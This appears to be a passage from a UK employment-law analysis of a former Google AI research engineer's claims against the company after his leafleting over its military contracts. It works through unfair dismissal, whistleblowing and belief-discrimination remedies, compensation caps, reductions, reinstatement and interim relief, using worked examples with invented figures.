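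Google's claim that he resigned makes it harder for the company to argue that dismissing him was proportionate, because its witnesses would have to say both that they did not dismiss him and that dismissing him was necessary. If Google thought he had left, it would have had no reason to consider a warning, so it may have no record of considering one. The lack of records would not automatically defeat the defence, since the tribunal decides for itself whether the response was proportionate.

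Whichever side wins on proportionality at the tribunal will probably also win any appeal on that point, because an appeal court normally considers only whether the tribunal applied the right test and reached a reasonable answer. In *Miller*, Bristol made seven main criticisms of the tribunal's assessment and thirty subsidiary points, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal rejected them all as disagreement with the result.

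If the tribunal finds that he resigned, he could still argue that the meetings with human resources were discriminatory. Google would find those meetings easier to justify than a dismissal, because asking someone to use a different channel is far less severe. But if human resources told him to stop linking Google to the war through any channel, it restricted the message itself, and he could win on that point even though he did not lose his job over it.

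## Was the dismissal unfair anyway, and what is each claim worth?

Even if Google acted for a reason unconnected with the engineer's whistleblowing or belief, the dismissal could still be unfair in the ordinary sense. This might be his easiest claim to win, because he would not need to prove anything about disclosures or philosophical beliefs. But he needs two years' service to bring it, and the main award is at most a year's pay.

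His belief claim could be worth the most. It has no cap, and since *Wicked Vision* it is the only claim that can compensate him for the distress of losing his job.

### What Google would have to show

Under section 98 of the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employer must show its main reason for a dismissal. That reason must be the employee's capability or qualifications, his conduct, redundancy, a legal bar on continuing the work, or "some other substantial reason" that could justify dismissal. The tribunal then decides whether the employer acted reasonably in treating that reason as sufficient. It takes account of the employer's size and administrative resources, so it would expect more of Google than of a small firm.

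Google's most obvious reason would be his conduct, meaning the leafleting and perhaps the emails. Tribunals usually ask whether the employer genuinely believed in the misconduct, had reasonable grounds for that belief and investigated properly. He probably wouldn't deny handing out the flyers, so the dispute would be about whether that was serious enough to justify dismissing him.

On that point the test favours employers. A tribunal must not substitute its own view for the employer's. If one reasonable employer might have dismissed him and another might have given him a final warning, the dismissal is fair. This test is more lenient than the proportionality test in the belief claim, where the tribunal makes its own assessment.

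Even so, the University of Bristol failed this test in *Miller*. The employment tribunal said it would have found the dismissal unfair even without discrimination, because Miller's conduct was not gross misconduct and the university had paid too little attention to lesser penalties. The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld this, adding that finding a dismissal disproportionate can sometimes do much to show that it was also outside the range of reasonable responses.

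Before dismissing Miller, Bristol appointed an investigator, commissioned a barrister's report and held a three-day disciplinary hearing. It sent him a 53-page dismissal letter, and three professors then heard his internal appeal. The reports about the engineer mention only meetings with human resources. Under Acas's code of practice on discipline, an employer should investigate, put the allegation to the employee in writing, hold a meeting to which he can bring a companion, and offer an appeal. The employer should also give a warning before dismissal unless the misconduct is very serious.

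### The problem with saying that he resigned

If the tribunal finds that Google dismissed him, Google's position that he resigned could weaken its defence. An employer doesn't normally hold a disciplinary hearing for someone it thinks has left, so Google may have no investigation, hearing or appeal to rely on.

Google would also struggle to prove that conduct was its reason for dismissing him, because witnesses who say they only processed a resignation can't easily also say they dismissed him for leafleting.

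As a more consistent fallback, Google could argue that it honestly but wrongly thought he had resigned, as the employer in *Ely* thought. That mistake could count as "some other substantial reason" for dismissal. Google would still have to show that it acted reasonably, and the tribunal would want to know whether anyone asked the engineer what he had meant. If human resources wrote to him, gave him a few days and got no answer, the dismissal might be fair. If he protested at once and Google refused to discuss it, the dismissal would be hard to defend.

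Google would be in a better position if it had started disciplinary proceedings before he supposedly resigned, because it would have records of what it thought he had done wrong. None of the reports mentions any proceedings.

### Two years' service

None of the reports gives the engineer's start date. To claim ordinary unfair dismissal, he generally needs to have joined Google by about September or October 2023. He needs no minimum service to claim that he was dismissed over his political opinions, or to bring the whistleblowing and discrimination claims.

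If an employer dismisses someone without the minimum notice required by law, that notice period normally counts towards their length of service. An engineer dismissed on the spot a few days short of two years could therefore still qualify, unless his conduct was serious enough to justify dismissal without notice.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 cuts the qualifying period to six months and removes the cap on compensation. According to Forbes Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), the new qualifying period applies only if the job ends on or after 1 January 2027, although the minimum notice period can again carry someone past that date. The cap is removed only if the job actually ends on or after that date. The engineer's job ended more than a year too early for either change.

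One reason for removing the cap, according to the UK government's *Factsheet*, is that it encourages people to bring complicated cases alleging discrimination as well as unfair dismissal, because discrimination awards have no limit. Google might hint that the engineer brought his belief claim to seek an unlimited award, but that would be a poor argument, since a claimant may choose the claim that pays best as long as he can prove it.

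### What each claim can pay

| Claim | Minimum service | Pay lost because the job ended | Injury to feelings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary unfair dismissal | Two years, with few exceptions | Up to £118,223 or 52 weeks' pay, whichever is lower | No |
| Whistleblowing dismissal | None | No cap | No |
| Whistleblowing detriment | None | Not available through this claim; other losses have no cap | Yes, for treatment before the job ended |
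| Belief discrimination | None | No cap | Yes, including for the dismissal |

Both unfair dismissal claims also carry a basic award. For most people it is one week's pay for each full year they worked between the ages of 22 and 40, with more for later years and less for earlier ones. For this calculation, a week's pay was capped at £719 when the engineer lost his job.

The compensatory award covers financial loss. The Employment Rights (Increase of Limits) Order 2026 raised its upper limit from £118,223 to £123,543 and the limit on a week's pay to £751, but the earlier limits apply to jobs that ended before 6 April 2026, including his, whether he left in September or October 2025. Most successful claimants receive far less than the cap. The UK government puts the median unfair dismissal award at £6,746 in 2023/24, based on 646 awards, though a well-paid engineer could lose that much in a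 few weeks.

Injury to feelings means the upset and humiliation caused by unlawful treatment. Tribunals value it using three ranges called the Vento bands, after a 2002 Court of Appeal case. According to Moore Barlow's *Vento bands update for 2026/2027*, the bands apply to whistleblowing as well as discrimination claims.

The bands that apply depend on when he filed his claim, not when he lost his job. The figures below come from the Employment Tribunals' *Employment Tribunal awards for injury to feelings and psychiatric injury* (2025) and the 2026 update.

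| Band | Claim filed from 6 April 2025 to 5 April 2026 | Claim filed on or after 6 April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower (less serious cases) | £1,200 to £12,100 | £1,300 to £12,600 |
| Middle | £12,100 to £36,400 | £12,600 to £37,700 |
| Upper (the most serious cases) | £36,400 to £60,700 | £37,700 to £62,900 |

Exceptional cases can exceed the upper band. His filing date is unreported, but which year's bands apply makes little difference to a middle-band award. An award for dismissal would often fall in the middle band, depending on how badly the dismissal affected him, while an award for a single warning would more likely fall in the lower band. Garrett's overturned award of £3,750, for example, was for a final written warning.

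If he proves that Google dismissed him for whistleblowing but loses the belief claim, he gets his lost earnings but, under *Wicked Vision*, nothing for the distress of being dismissed. He could still receive a smaller sum for distress if he proves that the earlier HR meetings were an unlawful detriment.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, because the engineer's salary, age and later employment are unknown. Suppose he earned £120,000 a year, was in his thirties and had three full years' service. Suppose he was then out of work for 18 months before finding a job at the same salary, so that he lost £180,000 in pay. Suppose the tribunal values his distress at £20,000 for the dismissal and £5,000 for an earlier warning. The example ignores tax, pension, bonuses, shares and interest.

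| Claim | Calculation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary unfair dismissal | £2,157 basic award + £118,223 (the cap) | £120,380 |
| Whistleblowing dismissal | £2,157 basic award + £180,000 | £182,157 |
| Whistleblowing detriment (the warning) | £5,000 for injury to feelings | £5,000 |
| Belief discrimination (the dismissal) | £180,000 + £20,000 for injury to feelings | £200,000 |

For an employee earning £80,000 a year, the cap would be £80,000, because it is the lower of the fixed sum and 52 weeks' pay. If the dismissal had taken effect in January 2027, there would be no cap, and the ordinary claim would be worth as much as the whistleblowing one.

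The 18 months may be too long. A claimant must make reasonable efforts to find other work, and Google could argue that an AI research engineer should have found a job sooner. If he was out of work for only six months, he lost £60,000. The cap would then not reduce his compensation, so the two unfair dismissal claims would be worth the same.

He might also have lost shares or bonuses, which could greatly increase the value of the uncapped claims. Tribunals normally add interest for the period before judgment to discrimination awards, but not to unfair dismissal awards. A long wait for a hearing would therefore widen the gap between the two awards.

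### Reductions for his own conduct

A tribunal can reduce both parts of an unfair dismissal award if the employee's blameworthy conduct contributed to the dismissal. Under the EAT's decision in *Hollier v Plysu*, the reduction is generally 25% if he was slightly to blame, 50% if the two sides were equally to blame, 75% if he was largely to blame and 100% if he was wholly to blame.

Miller lost 50% of his compensation because his public remarks about students were blameworthy and helped to cause his dismissal. The Employment Appeal Tribunal rejected Bristol's argument for a 100% reduction, since nothing in the findings suggested that he was wholly to blame.

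The 50% reduction applies only to Miller's unfair dismissal awards. Bristol asked for a matching reduction in his discrimination compensation, but the appeal judges refused to rule on it because the first tribunal had not yet considered that award. Tribunals can in principle reduce discrimination awards for a claimant's own fault, but they rarely do.

To have the engineer's compensation reduced, Google would have to identify something he did wrong. It could not sensibly rely on a protected disclosure or a reasonable expression of his belief. Its best argument would be that he kept leafleting after human resources clearly told him to stop, if it did. A vague hint would justify a much smaller reduction, or none.

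A tribunal can separately reduce compensation by up to 25% for a whistleblower who did not act in good faith. Google might seek this reduction by arguing that the engineer made his disclosures to help a union campaign, but wanting a union is not bad faith.

### The chance that he would have left anyway

Compensation covers what he lost because Google acted unlawfully. If he might have lost his job lawfully soon afterwards, the tribunal can reduce the award for either unfair dismissal or discrimination to reflect that chance.

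In August 2023, nearly two years after his dismissal, Miller posted that Jews were "overrepresented" in positions of power and were not discriminated against. The employment tribunal thought there was a 30% chance that Bristol would have fairly dismissed him over these posts by that October. The Employment Appeal Tribunal set this finding aside. The university had not argued that the posts were antisemitic, the dean who dismissed him had been "equivocal" about them, and the employment tribunal had not explained why they could lawfully count as misconduct. The employment tribunal must now decide the point again.

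That ruling leaves a 30% reduction possible, for Miller or anyone else, but Google would need evidence for any figure it proposed. It could use emails showing that managers were planning a formal warning, together with evidence that the engineer intended to ignore it. Simply asserting that he was bound to be dismissed eventually would not be enough.

Google might do better to argue that he would have resigned. He had asked colleagues whether their pay was worth it, and other DeepMind staff later left over the company's military contracts. Computer Weekly reported that by May 2026 Google had agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its models on classified projects, despite opposition from more than 600 employees. A tribunal could think there was a real chance he would have left over that agreement. He could answer that he had stayed despite his objections to Nimbus.

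If the tribunal finds a 30% chance that his job would have ended lawfully after six months, he recovers the first £60,000 in full and 70% of the remaining £120,000, for a total of £144,000. The last column then reduces the unfair dismissal awards by 50% for his own conduct, as in *Miller*.

| Claim | No reductions | 30% chance of leaving after six months | The same, with 50% off for his conduct |
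| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary unfair dismissal | £120,380 | £120,380 | £73,079 |
| Whistleblowing dismissal | £182,157 | £146,157 | £73,079 |
| Belief discrimination (the dismissal) | £200,000 | £164,000 | £164,000, if the tribunal makes no reduction for fault |

The 30% chance does not reduce his award in the ordinary unfair dismissal claim, because the tribunal makes the reductions before it applies the cap, and £144,000 is still above the cap. A further 50% reduction brings the loss down to £72,000, which is below the cap. The whistleblowing claim is then worth no more than the ordinary claim, and the belief claim is worth more than twice as much as either.

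### An increase for ignoring the Acas code

A tribunal can increase an award by up to 25% if the employer unreasonably failed to follow the Acas code. This applies to unfair dismissal, detriment and discrimination claims, according to a list published by Employment Cases Update. In the example, the increase could add up to £50,000 to the belief award before any reductions, but nothing to the ordinary unfair dismissal award, which has already reached the cap.

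Whether he could get it may again depend on the supposed resignation, because the code covers disciplinary action and grievances. If Google was really punishing him for the flyers, it should have followed the code, but if it honestly thought he had left, it could argue that the code did not apply. A tribunal may also reduce his award by up to 25% if he unreasonably failed to follow the code himself, for instance by ignoring an offer of an appeal.

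### Winning more than one claim

He cannot add the totals in the table together, because section 126 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 prevents a tribunal from compensating the same loss under both unfair dismissal and discrimination law. If he won every claim in the example, with no reductions, he would recover the £180,000 once. He would also receive the basic award of £2,157, £20,000 for the distress of the dismissal and £5,000 for the earlier warning, for a total of £207,157.

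The tribunal would also have to avoid paying twice for the same distress. If it found that the warning was both a whistleblowing detriment and discrimination, it would not award him £5,000 for each.

If he wins the belief claim over his dismissal, the whistleblowing dismissal claim adds very little money. It is still worth pursuing in case the belief claim fails, particularly if he has less than two years' service, since he would otherwise get no compensation for his lost earnings.

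### Could he get his job back?

A tribunal that finds a dismissal unfair can order the employer to reinstate the employee in his old job or re-engage him in a comparable one. It considers whether he wants to return, whether his return is practicable, and, if he was partly to blame for the dismissal, whether an order would be fair. Tribunals rarely make these orders. There are no reports that the engineer has asked for one, and he may not want to return to a company he accuses of helping a genocide.

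This remedy is available only for unfair dismissal. If he had less than two years' service and won only the belief claim, the tribunal could recommend steps to Google but could not order it to take him back.

An employer can refuse to obey a reinstatement or re-engagement order, but it has to pay more. On top of the usual compensation, the tribunal normally makes an additional award of 26 to 52 weeks' pay, subject to the weekly limit. In some cases, the tribunal can also exceed the cap on the compensatory award.

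Thompsons describes how this worked for Duxbury, a senior lecturer whom the University of Huddersfield dismissed in January 2020. The tribunal ordered the university to take him back and pay him £67,469.78. When it refused, the tribunal lifted the cap so that it could award him that sum plus a basic award of £11,025 and an additional award of £27,300. A later ruling in the case held that a tribunal can lift the cap only if the employee would otherwise receive less than the sum due under the original order.

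Suppose the tribunal orders Google to reinstate the engineer and pay the £180,000 he lost in the example, and Google refuses. The capped award and the additional award, which is at most about £39,000 at current limits, would together fall short of £180,000, so the tribunal could raise the cap enough to bring the total to that amount. He would then recover his full loss without winning either the whistleblowing or the belief claim.

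### Interim relief

Some employees can apply for interim relief, which keeps their pay going until the hearing. A tribunal that grants it can send the employee back to work if the employer agrees, or order the employer to keep paying him without requiring him to work. At the salary in the example, that pay would be £10,000 a month before tax.

Interim relief is available for a whistleblowing dismissal, but not for ordinary unfair dismissal or a belief claim. To seek it, the engineer would have had to file his claim within seven days of his job ending, and a tribunal cannot extend that deadline, according to the Employment Tribunals' *Applications for interim relief* (2026). The Employment Tribunals' *Mr Neil Harrison v FMH Conveyors International Ltd* (2026) records that a tribunal refused an application in April 2026 because the man's job had ended on 19 March and he did not apply until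 14 April. Applicants for interim relief do not need to go through Acas first for the unfair dismissal claim.

If the engineer did not apply for interim relief within a week of leaving in autumn 2025, he cannot do so now, but that would not count against his main claim. Most applications fail because the claimant must show a "pretty good chance" of winning, which tribunals treat as much closer to certainty than "more likely than not". The judge usually decides from documents, without oral evidence, in a hearing of no more than three hours.

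He would have struggled to meet that standard. According to the guidance, success is even less likely when the parties dispute whether a resignation was really a dismissal. He would also have had to show a strong case that his flyers or other messages were protected disclosures, and a judge could hardly have resolved both issues in an afternoon.
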